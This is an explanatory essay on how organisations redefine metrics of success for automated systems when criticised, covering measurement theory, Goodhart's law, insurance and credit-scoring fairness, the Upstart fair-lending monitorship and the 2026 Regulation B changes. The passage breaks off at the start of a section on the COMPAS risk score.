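# How industries redefine success when their automated systems are criticised

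## What it means to change a definition of success

A definition of success is the rule an organisation uses to decide, and to report to others, whether a system does its job. Automated systems depend heavily on such rules because they make too many decisions for anyone to check one by one, such as which applicants get a loan, which posts stay up and when a car brakes. When critics attack an automated system, its owner can change the system or the rule. Organisations have changed the rule in insurance, credit scoring, criminal justice, social media, driving and the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these changes evaded the criticism, some improved the rule, and a few did both.

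Suppose users of an online forum post 1,960 abusive messages in a month, and the forum removes 100 of them. An automatic filter found 98 of those 100, and users reported the other two. The forum's owner can say that the filter found 98% of the abuse the forum removed, while a critic with the same data can say that it caught 5% of all the abuse. Both percentages are correct, but they have different denominators. The owner divides the 98 messages by the 100 removed, and the critic divides them by the 1,960 posted. The owner's percentage measures how often the software found the removed messages before users did, and the critic's measures how much of the forum's abuse the filter stops.

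The 98% also takes much less work to calculate. The forum's log lists the 100 removals, but to get the figure of 1,960, somebody has to read a large sample of messages by hand and estimate the total from it. So an owner who publishes the 98% may be hiding the 5%, or may not have it. Facebook has long published a rate calculated like the 98%, and outsiders have had to ask whether the company was hiding its equivalent of the 5% or didn't have one.

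### Constructs, operationalisations and metrics

People want the forum's users to be safe from abuse. Safety is a *construct*, something people care about but cannot observe directly. An *operationalisation* is a rule that turns a construct into something measurable, such as counting the messages that break the forum's rules and calculating the share that the filter removes. The resulting number, which stands for the construct in reports and arguments, is a *metric*.

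The terms "construct" and "operationalisation" come from the quantitative social sciences. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought them to the study of automated systems. It argues that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing, and that many of the harms people blame on these systems arise from mismatches between the two.

Even height, which seems to need no theory, involves choices, such as whether to count shoes or hair. Standing height is the wrong quantity for designing a wheelchair user's kitchen. Measurements also contain error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height, but if they tend in one direction, the average stays biased however much data anyone collects. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate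 their height, but men do so more often and by more.

The choice of measure has more serious consequences when the quantity is less tangible. The British benefits system Universal Credit depends on each claimant's monthly income, which its designers measured as the wages that reached the claimant's account within a one-month window. Human Rights Watch found that a person who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. American health systems use software to pick patients for extra care, and much of it measures need by cost. But patients with poor access to care cost less at the same level of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it picked were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in their health.

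In the hospital case, everyone agreed on the construct. The programmes were for the patients with the greatest needs, and health data could show that cost was a poor stand-in for need. Fairness is harder because people disagree about the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested" because it has several meanings, which vary with context and sometimes conflict. They distinguish disputes about method, over how to measure an agreed meaning, from disputes about values, over which meaning to measure. They think much of the technical argument over fairness formulas is about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people the systems affect to take part.

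Different definitions of fairness can lead to different verdicts on the same change to a system, and more data would not settle which verdict is right. Most fairness metrics measure fairness as equality, according to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), although political philosophers have long defended two alternatives: giving priority to those in greater need, and making sure that everyone has enough. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for another, and its owner lowers its accuracy for the first group to 85%. This is a clear improvement by the equality standard but a loss by the priority standard, since nobody in greater need gained anything. If 80% accuracy is enough, it makes no difference by the sufficiency standard.

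*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds that people who design unfairness measurements for generative AI (systems that produce text and images) have focused mostly on how to measure unfairness and have often neglected to work out what it means in the setting at hand.

Even safety can be measured in several ways. A factory reporting on its safety has to decide whether to count every injury or only those that keep someone off work, whether to divide by workers or by hours, and whether to include people who live downwind of the chimney. People can reasonably object to any of these choices, but some are still better than others. Cost, for example, is a worse measure of medical need than health is, whatever one's politics. *Construct validity* is how well a metric measures the construct it is named after, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree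 and has to rest on argument.

### Four kinds of change

A definition of success has several parts, and whoever sets it can change any one of them. The invented forum could change its definition in four ways.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The metric | Share of abusive messages that the filter removes | Average time the forum takes to answer a user's report |
| The denominator | 98 of 1,960 abusive messages: 5% | 98 of 100 removed messages: 98% |
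| The threshold | Readers grade abuse from 1 to 5, and grade 2 upwards counts: 98 of 1,960, or 5% | Only grade 4 upwards counts: 98 of 392, or 25% |
| The meaning of a word | A "safe" forum is one where users seldom meet abuse | A "safe" forum is one where users can block whoever abuses them |

The threshold row is calculated as if all 98 messages the filter caught were severe. On that assumption, the rate rises fivefold although the filter is no better and there are no fewer messages. This doesn't necessarily mean the forum's owner has cheated. If grade 2 included mild sarcasm, the old threshold was a bad one, because a rate that counted sarcasm together with death threats gave readers little information.

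A careful reader can usually detect a new metric, denominator or threshold by comparing the small print of two annual reports. A new meaning is easier to miss, because a sentence such as "we are committed to a safe forum" can stay the same for ten years while the commitment it describes changes.

A change of any of these kinds is a *strategic redefinition* if whoever makes it does so to escape criticism or an obligation.

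### Why this is not Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which people often use to explain such changes, describes a different process. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England around 1970, when the Bank wanted to know whether it could predict how much money the public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. In his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the relationship looked stable for both a broad measure of money, £M3, and a narrower one, M1. The Bank preferred £M3 as its guide, and used Goodhart's results as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, and £M3 rose sharply. Its relationship with incomes and interest rates broke down within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it, while the one for M1 held. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years,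 and almost everywhere the measure that failed worst was the one the central bank had chosen.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that any regular pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This wording comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account, reposted by a central-banking blog; the wording in the memoir is slightly different. Marilyn Strathern later restated the idea in the form most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

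Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who evaluated social programmes, stated a similar law in the same period. The more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt that number, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers can raise it by not recording a complaint until they have solved it. This reduces the number of recorded crimes in the denominator but leaves the definition of "clearance rate" unchanged.

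In Goodhart's and Campbell's cases, people change their behaviour to suit a fixed metric, whereas a redefinition changes the metric and can leave behaviour as it was. One can lead to the other, as happened in Texarkana, in the United States. Schools there hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them by the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, an example of Campbell's law. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors argued in their defence that the agreed goal had been only to raise scores on that test. That defence redefined success by replacing the construct with the metric.

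According to Goodhart's account, authorities that have announced a target want to show that they have met it, so they may hold back from intervening when they notice someone manipulating the result.

### Words that keep their approval

The literature on this change of meaning begins with the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, who in 1938 described the persuasive definition. Such a definition gives a familiar word a new meaning "without substantially changing its emotive meaning", the approval or disapproval the word carries. In his main example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, one speaker says a friend lacks culture because the friend has had little schooling, makes grammatical mistakes and reaches for obvious literary references. Another speaker grants all of this, but replies that culture in the true sense is imaginative sensitivity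 and originality, which the friend has in plenty. The two agree on the facts about the friend, but the second speaker has attached the admiration that goes with the word "culture" to different qualities.

*Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1997) quotes a passage in which Aldous Huxley makes the same point as satire. Huxley's speaker says that brewers' trade papers are full of praise for "true temperance", meaning a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

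Stevenson did not regard persuasive definitions as tricks. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from CNRS, the French national research organisation, quotes him as saying that such a definition usually works by giving a vague word "greater precision within the boundaries of its customary vagueness". Anyone who turns "fair" or "safe" into a formula does the same, making the word precise while keeping its approving tone. There is no other way to measure fairness or safety, so the fact that a metric redefines a word in this way is not evidence against the metric.

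Aberdein asks how to tell legitimate persuasive definitions from illegitimate ones, and compares them with scientific redefinition. The Copernicans changed the meaning of "planet" from a body that goes round the earth to one that goes round the sun. They did so in the middle of an argument and in a way that suited their side, but the new concept was better. On Aberdein's account, someone who redefines a word promises to justify the change, by giving the theory behind it and a reason for keeping the old word instead of coining a new one. He also warns that the accusation of persuasive definition is much easier to make than to rebut. If critics can make it against any change they dislike, it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular change is legitimate.

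### Motive and merit

The Copernican case shows that why someone changed a definition is a separate question from whether the new definition is better. Disputes over metrics tend to confuse the two. A single change can be both "strategic redefinition" and *conceptual progress*, because the first term describes the motive for the change and the second means that the new definition captures the construct better, whoever benefits.

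Suppose a newspaper prints the forum's 5%, and a week later the owner stops reporting the share of abusive messages caught and starts reporting how often a user who opens a message finds abuse in it. The owner may well have wanted to hide the 5%. But a threat that ten thousand people read does more harm than an insult that nobody opens, and only the new metric reflects this. A bad metric can also be chosen without bad motives. In the hospital case, nobody need have wished Black patients ill. Cost was available and looked like a reasonable proxy, but it was a bad one.

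Timing and internal documents both bear on motive, but each is weaker evidence than it looks. Timing is the easiest to establish, and a change that comes straight after bad publicity invites suspicion. Yet criticism is also how organisations find out that a metric is faulty, and an honest owner might change it just as quickly. Internal documents would be far better evidence, because they could show which alternatives the staff considered and whether anyone worked out in advance how each would make the company look. Companies seldom publish them, so outsiders mostly see them after a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a leak. Even a full archive might not settle the matter, because people easily believe in a measure that flatters them, and Stevenson allowed that the purpose behind a persuasive definition can be unconscious.

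If whoever redefines success gains from the change, they had an incentive to make it, but almost any change benefits somebody. Critics have incentives too. A campaigner who quoted the forum's 5% while it was low may switch to the raw number of abusive messages once the rate climbs. The more useful question is whether the owner would have made the same change if it had made the figures worse. A single case rarely shows this, but a long record can. If every revision over ten years improved the owner's numbers, honest learning is an unlikely explanation, while an owner who has adopted several unflattering measures has earned some trust.

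Outsiders can investigate the merit of a new definition more easily than the motive behind it. With the two definitions and a sample of the data, they can work out whether messages or views are the better basis for measuring exposure to abuse, without knowing what the forum's owner intended.

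## Insurance and credit scoring: fairness defined as accurate prediction

Insurers and lenders were sorting people by predicted risk long before they had computers. When critics accused them of discrimination, both industries answered that a decision is fair if the prediction behind it is accurate. This new definition of "fair" gave the companies an advantage in the argument because they held the data.

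### Race-based rates and the Massachusetts bill

In 1881 American life insurance companies began to set rates by race, and Prudential and Metropolitan gave their Black policyholders worse terms than white ones. Cooperative insurers charged all their members the same, whatever their age, health or race, so a fair price could also mean an equal price. When civil rights activists objected to the race-based rates, the companies pointed to the difference in average death rates.

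*The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) draws on the work of the historian Dan Bouk to describe how this defence failed in Massachusetts. In 1884, Julius C. Chappelle, a Black state representative born in South Carolina before the Civil War, proposed a bill to forbid race-based insurance rates. Its opponents cited statistics of deaths. Chappelle and his allies argued instead about what Black Americans could achieve in the future if they had the chance of equality. The bill passed, and Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey passed similar ones.

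Chappelle's side won without having to show that the death statistics were wrong. Their argument can be read as an objection to the forecast. A life insurance policy may pay out decades after its sale, so past death rates are a good guide only if the conditions that produced them continue. Better data could answer that objection. The argument can also be read as a moral objection that better data could not answer, because it holds that a company should not charge people extra for the effects of oppression even if it forecasts those effects correctly.

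### "Actuarial fairness"

The same dispute returned in the 1970s, when many Americans were angry about redlining, the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones. Civil rights and feminist activists argued that insurers discriminated when they priced policies by risk group. The industry answered with *actuarial fairness*, the view that a price is fair if it matches the customer's predicted risk. Insurers spread the idea through campaigns and advertisements. According to the historian Caley Horan, whose work Ochigame summarises, they presented fairness as a technical matter that the activists could not understand, and described sorting customers by risk as objective and apolitical.

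The activists had some legal support from *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's water and power department had made female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the difference in life expectancy, but the Supreme Court ruled that employment law protects individuals, and that an employer may not charge a woman more because women as a group live longer. The ruling did not stop insurers from using sex to price the policies they sold directly to customers. Activists wanted a federal law to ban the practice, known as unisex insurance legislation, but the industry's campaign for actuarial fairness had defeated it by the early 1980s.

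The best defence of actuarial fairness is that an insurer who ignores risk can go out of business. Suppose a company insures 100 drivers who cost it $200 a year each and 100 who cost it $600. A single price of $400 covers the claims. If a rival offers the low-risk drivers a policy for $250, they leave, and the first company has to charge the rest $600. No single insurer could therefore stop pricing by risk on its own. This is a weaker argument against a law that bans the practice for every insurer, although some low-risk customers might then go without insurance if it is optional.

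The slogan that people should pay for their own risk also leaves out the insurer's choice of how to estimate that risk. Suppose the drivers who are cheaper to insure in this example are the ones who drive little, and 75 of them are women, while 75 of the 100 who drive a lot are men. The insurer could set prices by sex or by mileage.

| Driver | Price if the insurer sorts by sex | Price if it sorts by mileage |
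|---|---|---|
| Woman who drives little | $300 | $200 |
| Woman who drives a lot | $300 | $600 |
| Man who drives little | $500 | $200 |
| Man who drives a lot | $500 | $600 |

Under both systems the insurer collects $80,000 and pays out $80,000, and each group's premiums cover its own claims. Yet a man who drives little pays $500 when the insurer groups drivers by sex and $200 when it groups them by mileage, so his "own risk" depends on which group the insurer puts him in. Mileage predicts claims better in this example, which makes it the better basis by the insurer's own standard, but the insurer would have to start collecting it, while its form already records sex.

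Ochigame's main criticism is that the industry reduced discrimination to inaccurate prediction and left out larger questions, such as whether private companies should sort people by risk at all. The criticism is right about the definition, because more accurate forecasts don't determine how people should share costs, such as whether the healthy should help pay for the sick, or men for women's longer retirements.

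### How a scorecard works

Lenders used to rely largely on reports of an applicant's "character", which investigators compiled from personal interviews. According to the historian Josh Lauer, credit bureaus began to adopt statistical scoring widely in the 1960s, and its sellers marketed it as a replacement for these reports.

A scorecard assigns points to a loan applicant's answers. To make one, a lender sorts a sample of old loans into repaid and defaulted, then looks for answers that are more common in one group than in the other. The scorecard below comes from an invented sample of 900 repaid loans and 100 defaults.

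| Answer on the application | Share of repaid loans | Share of defaults | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 60% | 30% | +20 |
| Rents | 40% | 70% | −16 |
| No missed payment in the past year | 90% | 60% | +12 |
| Missed payment in the past year | 10% | 40% | −40 |
| Five years or more in current job | 55% | 35% | +13 |
| Less than five years in current job | 45% | 65% | −11 |

Each answer earns 20 × log₂(share of repaid loans ÷ share of defaults) points. An answer twice as common among repaid loans as among defaults earns 20 points, and one half as common loses 20. The lender adds up the points and approves everyone above a cut-off. With a cut-off of zero, a tenant with a steady job and no missed payments scores 9 and gets the loan, while a homeowner with the same job and one missed payment scores −7 and does not.

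In the sample as a whole, nine borrowers repaid for each one who defaulted. Each additional 20 points doubles those odds, so a score of 20 predicts 18 repayments for each default. The doubling is exact only if the answers are unrelated to each other. But homeowners tend to keep their jobs longer, so scorecard makers estimate all the points together to avoid counting the same advantage twice.

This scorecard would approve Black and white applicants at different rates even though it does not include race, because a smaller share of Black Americans own their homes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, puts the gap in homeownership at 30 percentage points in 2022. Whether this makes the scorecard unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Defenders can say that the points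 reflect how homeowners and tenants have repaid, while critics can say that the scorecard extends an existing inequality in housing to credit.

### From a threatened ban to a proof of compliance

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, mainly to stop lenders from discriminating against women, and two years later extended it to race, religion, national origin and age, among other traits. The law threatened Fair, Isaac & Company, which sold scorecards and later became known for the FICO score. A scorecard rates applicants by how other people with the same answers have behaved, which is close to what many supporters of the law wanted to prevent. One proposed extension of the law would have banned scorecards.

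Martha Poon, a social scientist whose research Ochigame summarises, shows how Fair, Isaac avoided the ban by stressing the objectivity of statistics. The company also helped to establish scoring as the proper way for lenders to show that they were obeying the law.

Regulation B, the federal rules that put the Act into practice, wrote this idea into law by defining an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The lender must derive such a system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, design it to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, and retest it periodically. The system must also be "developed and validated using accepted statistical principles and methodology". Regulation B calls every other way of evaluating applicants, including a loan officer's personal judgment, a "judgmental system". Meeting the definition allows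 a lender to use an applicant's age as a variable, within limits that protect the elderly, but no lender may use race or sex.

Fair, Isaac had a commercial motive, since a ban would have destroyed its product, but there was also a strong case for the change. A scorecard gives the same points for the same answers whoever the applicant is. An examiner can read it, test it on old loans and find out which answers matter, but can't do this with a loan officer's private opinion of somebody's character. People whom a local banker would have turned away on sight could now qualify on their records.

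The test for a sound system covers the lender's data, methods and business, but not how different groups fare. From 1977, another part of Regulation B covered this with an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the same advocacy group, reproduces the official commentary. Under that commentary, a practice that looked neutral could be illegal if it had "a disproportionately negative impact" on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. Lawyers call such an effect *disparate impact*, and use *disparate treatment* for treating people differently because of their group. So for almost fifty years, accuracy helped a lender justify a scorecard but was not enough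 on its own.

### The Federal Reserve's test for proxies

In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affected different groups. This was hard because lenders generally may not ask most applicants their race, and credit records do not include it. The *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) therefore matched about 300,000 anonymous credit records from the bureau TransUnion with Social Security files, which list race, sex and date of birth. The credit records showed people's credit histories in June 2003 and how they had handled their debts by the end of 2004.

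When scores were converted to percentiles of the whole population, the average was about 54 for white people, 38 for Hispanic people and 26 for Black people. The scores predicted who would fall behind on payments, both within each group and overall. Black borrowers fell behind somewhat more often than white borrowers with the same scores, so on average the scores slightly overestimated how well Black borrowers would repay, which is the opposite of the error many critics expected.

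The Federal Reserve's economists also checked whether any characteristic in the credit records was a proxy for race, meaning that it predicted default only, or mainly, because it revealed a borrower's race. They built a scoring model from more than 300 characteristics, then estimated it again in ways that removed the influence of race, for example by using only white borrowers. A proxy for race would have lost its predictive power in these versions. The economists found no evidence of proxies for race, ethnicity or sex. Some characteristics, such as the length of a credit history, were partly proxies for age, which slightly lowered the scores of older people and raised those of younger ones. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores implied because their short credit histories looked like those of young people.

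This is good evidence against the charge that credit scores are proxies for race. But missed payments can predict default equally well in every group and still be more common among people with less money to fall back on. They would then pass the test for proxies while lowering the poorer group's average score. The study therefore supports the industry's claim that its scores are accurate, but leaves open whether accurate scores are fair.

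The report also concluded that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get, although it could not cleanly separate this effect from other changes in lending in the same years.

### Legislators who wanted a reason

Insurers also began to use credit records to set car insurance prices. They had evidence that people with poor credit made more claims. Many state legislators still objected, and the sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied their objections in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019).

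Insurers again appealed to actuarial fairness, arguing that the scores were fair to use because they predicted claims. Kiviat found that policymakers wanted more than a correlation. They asked why a late credit card payment should have anything to do with a car crash, and proposed explanations of their own. If people with bad credit were careless in general, charging them more seemed reasonable. But some people had bad credit because they had fallen ill, lost a job or gone through a divorce, and policymakers thought it wrong to treat them like people who had been irresponsible. Many states then allowed the scores but required exceptions for people whose credit had suffered from such events.

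The exceptions make little sense if fairness means accurate prediction. A person whose credit collapsed after an illness might make as many claims as anyone else with the same score, and the legislators did not ask insurers to show that such people make fewer. They judged fairness by whether people deserved the price they paid.

The legislators' approach has weaknesses. Someone has to decide which misfortunes count, and customers have to know about the exception and produce the paperwork. People can also easily invent explanations for why a number predicts something, and an explanation that sounds fair may be false. Insurers could reasonably reply that a tested correlation is better evidence than a legislator's guess about carelessness. But the legislators had understood the insurers' argument and rejected it, which undermines the industry's old suggestion that its critics did not understand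 the mathematics.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of a dispute over accuracy in lending concerns Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to evaluate applicants for consumer loans, mostly for banks. Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default, or to repay early, which costs the lender interest. The software uses these predictions to calculate an interest rate. If the rate is higher than any participating lender allows, the applicant gets no loan.

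Upstart's model considers an applicant's education, among other things. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report arguing that the use of this information penalised people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an outside monitor test its model. They chose the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, which worked with statisticians and published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

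Before the testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average admission test scores. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes how Upstart adjusted the incomes. If graduates of minority-serving colleges earned $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earned $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earned $44,000 would be 10% above its group's average, so the model would treat it like a college in the other group whose graduates earned $55,000. Upstart deliberately replaced true incomes with adjusted ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fairness requires only accuracy.

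The monitor looked for proxies, much as the Federal Reserve had, and found no evidence that any single variable was standing in for race, national origin, sex or age. It could not rule out that the model was combining harmless variables into a proxy.

The monitor assessed disparate impact using the three steps that courts use. An examiner first asks whether the model puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If it does, the lender has to show that the model serves a legitimate business need. The last step is to look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that serves the same need with less harm to the group.

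To measure the disadvantage, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 45% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.80. American employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 is worrying, and the monitor chose a stricter threshold of 0.90. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below it. The monitor did not adjust for income or credit history, because there might be better criteria to use instead, and it stressed that a gap alone did not prove a violation.

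Dave Girouard, Upstart's chief executive, told a committee of the House of Representatives in May 2021 that a more accurate model leads to more approvals, "especially for underserved demographic groups, such as Black and Hispanic applicants" (Girouard, 2021). He was comparing Upstart's model with a traditional one, while the monitor compared Black applicants with white ones under Upstart's model. Both could be right. If a traditional lender approves 40% of white and 20% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 60% and 48%, many more Black applicants get loans, but the ratio of Black to white approval rates is still only 0.80.

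When the monitor reported the gap, Upstart called it "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Upstart may well be right, but its statement leaves open whether it could have made the gap smaller.

### When is another model accurate enough?

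To find out, the monitor's statisticians built many versions of the model, dropping different combinations of variables and changing the settings that control how the software learns. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of them, Model 2 and Model 4, which would both have approved more Black applicants. The table compares them with the model Upstart was using.

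| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The points of error come from a confidential Upstart measure that covers both default and early repayment. Upstart calculates it by dividing its past loans into parts, training the model on all but one, testing it on the part left out, and repeating this until it has tested every part. The monitor used the variation in results between parts to estimate that, if Upstart repeated the process with different loans, its average error would be within 10 points of the original figure about two times in three.

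The monitor proposed to use this range as the standard. Upstart had been willing to deploy its model knowing that the error might turn out 10 points higher than expected, so it had little reason to object to an alternative with an expected error 4.8 points higher. Model 2 met this standard and Model 4 did not. Upstart had replaced the model under test by the time the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended the method for future models rather than Model 2 itself.

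Upstart declined. It argued that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, because the investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy. It therefore rejected any alternative model that was reliably less accurate. To compare two models, Upstart tests both on the same loans and looks at the difference between their errors. A small difference can be reliable if it is consistent, even when each model's errors vary much more from loan to loan.

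Upstart's method is statistically the better way to find out which of two models is more accurate, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference would matter to the business. It had some evidence that it might not. In one experiment, the statisticians trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it beat the baseline on two of the five subsets of those newer loans. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single test on a simplified model and some information from the later loans had leaked into the alternative's design. Model 2 also did as well as Upstart's own model on predictions of default alone.

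The monitor's standard is also flawed because the width of its range depends on how Upstart runs its tests. When the monitor allowed for the larger number of tests Upstart normally uses, the range shrank from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 only just passed. A standard for acceptable loss of accuracy should depend on money or harm to borrowers, not on the amount of test data.

The profit estimates are more relevant, and they partly support each side. A loss of 3.6% is not trivial for an investor. Upstart would probably have gained from Model 2 at first, because it earns a fee for every loan an applicant accepts, but investors who earned less might later have taken their money elsewhere. All these estimates assume that Upstart's current model is exactly right about every borrower, but the monitor found signs that it predicted too many defaults.

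Upstart can see whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the model wrongly refuses someone who would have repaid, the mistake never appears in the company's records, and the next model is trained on the same incomplete data. The model's accuracy is therefore measured only on people who were accepted, which is a poor basis for judging whether it is too hard on those it refuses.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) records the impasse. Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the threshold of 0.90 for starting a search for alternative models. But engineers tune a lender's existing model to maximise performance on the lender's chosen metric, so almost any alternative will perform slightly worse on it. The monitor warned that a lender will "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative if it accepts only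 those that are at least as accurate, and that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach could reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. The company also offered to design a special programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the advocacy groups and the monitor chose not to take part.

The monitor's point is the strongest one in the dispute. Upstart used accuracy to choose its model and then used the same measure to decide whether any fairer model was acceptable, which almost guaranteed that it would reject them. Model 2 may still have been the wrong choice, but to justify rejecting it, Upstart needed to show that the lost accuracy mattered in practice. According to Relman Colfax, some other lenders set a limit in advance on how much accuracy they will give up, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure,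 and will consider any fairer model that stays within it.

The monitor found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were below the level it had set for further investigation. In the announcement that ended the project, Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), an Upstart executive said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". The announcement's summary also reported that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities", so the advocacy groups, too, presented differences below the threshold as no disparities.

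Upstart also tests whether its model overestimates the risk of default for one group compared with another. This test relies on another definition of fairness, based on the model's errors. Definitions of this kind were central to the dispute over the COMPAS risk score in criminal justice.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

The monitor's argument depended on the effects test, because that test could oblige a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B, proposed removing the test from the regulation and allowed 32 days for comments. It received about 64,500, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, largely as proposed,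 with effect from 21 July.

The old regulation stated that Congress intended the effects test to apply to credit. The new one states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A lender can still break the law by using a criterion that looks neutral, but only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy in order to favour or harm a group. The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, and it further restricts programmes run for profit.

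In the summary on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the CFPB says the change brings the regulation into line with the statute. NCLC replies that regulators and courts had read the statute the other way for fifty years, and that Congress had amended it several times without objecting. The change was also part of a wider policy. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, and the bureau had already dropped it from its inspections and enforcement before the rule took effect, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices many non-bank lenders, also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

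Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, whose lawyers include Relman Colfax, sued in Washington in May 2026. The National Urban League and an association of community developers, represented by the Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center, sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. Several of the rule's best-informed critics therefore have a professional stake in the effects test, and lenders have a financial stake in its removal.

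In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block a New Jersey rule that recognises disparate impact. It makes a serious argument that liability for unequal outcomes pushes lenders towards decisions that take race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Upstart case shows that this worry has some basis. Model 2 would not have known any applicant's race, but the monitor used estimates of race to pick it from the candidate models. Statistics cannot settle whether that counts as treating people differently by race or as checking a tool for side effects, because the dispute is about what discrimination means.

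The effects test survives under some state laws and under the Fair Housing Act, which still covers mortgages. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows disparate impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the new rule to matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and other credit not secured by a home. For an ordinary personal loan, the bureau now holds that federal credit law does not require a lender to adopt a model like Model 2, even if it would predict defaults just as well and approve more Black applicants.

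## The COMPAS risk score: a dispute over which error rates matter

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a questionnaire and software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now called Equivant), replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness. Researchers then proved that, in ordinary conditions, no score could satisfy both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's.

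The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials answer from records. The questions cover earlier arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not race. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of missing a court date. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe told ProPublica what kinds of factors went into the formula but kept the calculation secret.

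Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Other courts used them for parole and sentencing. In Wisconsin, a man named Loomis challenged his sentence after COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales in his report. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, the state's Supreme Court upheld the use of the scores in sentencing, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

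### What ProPublica counted

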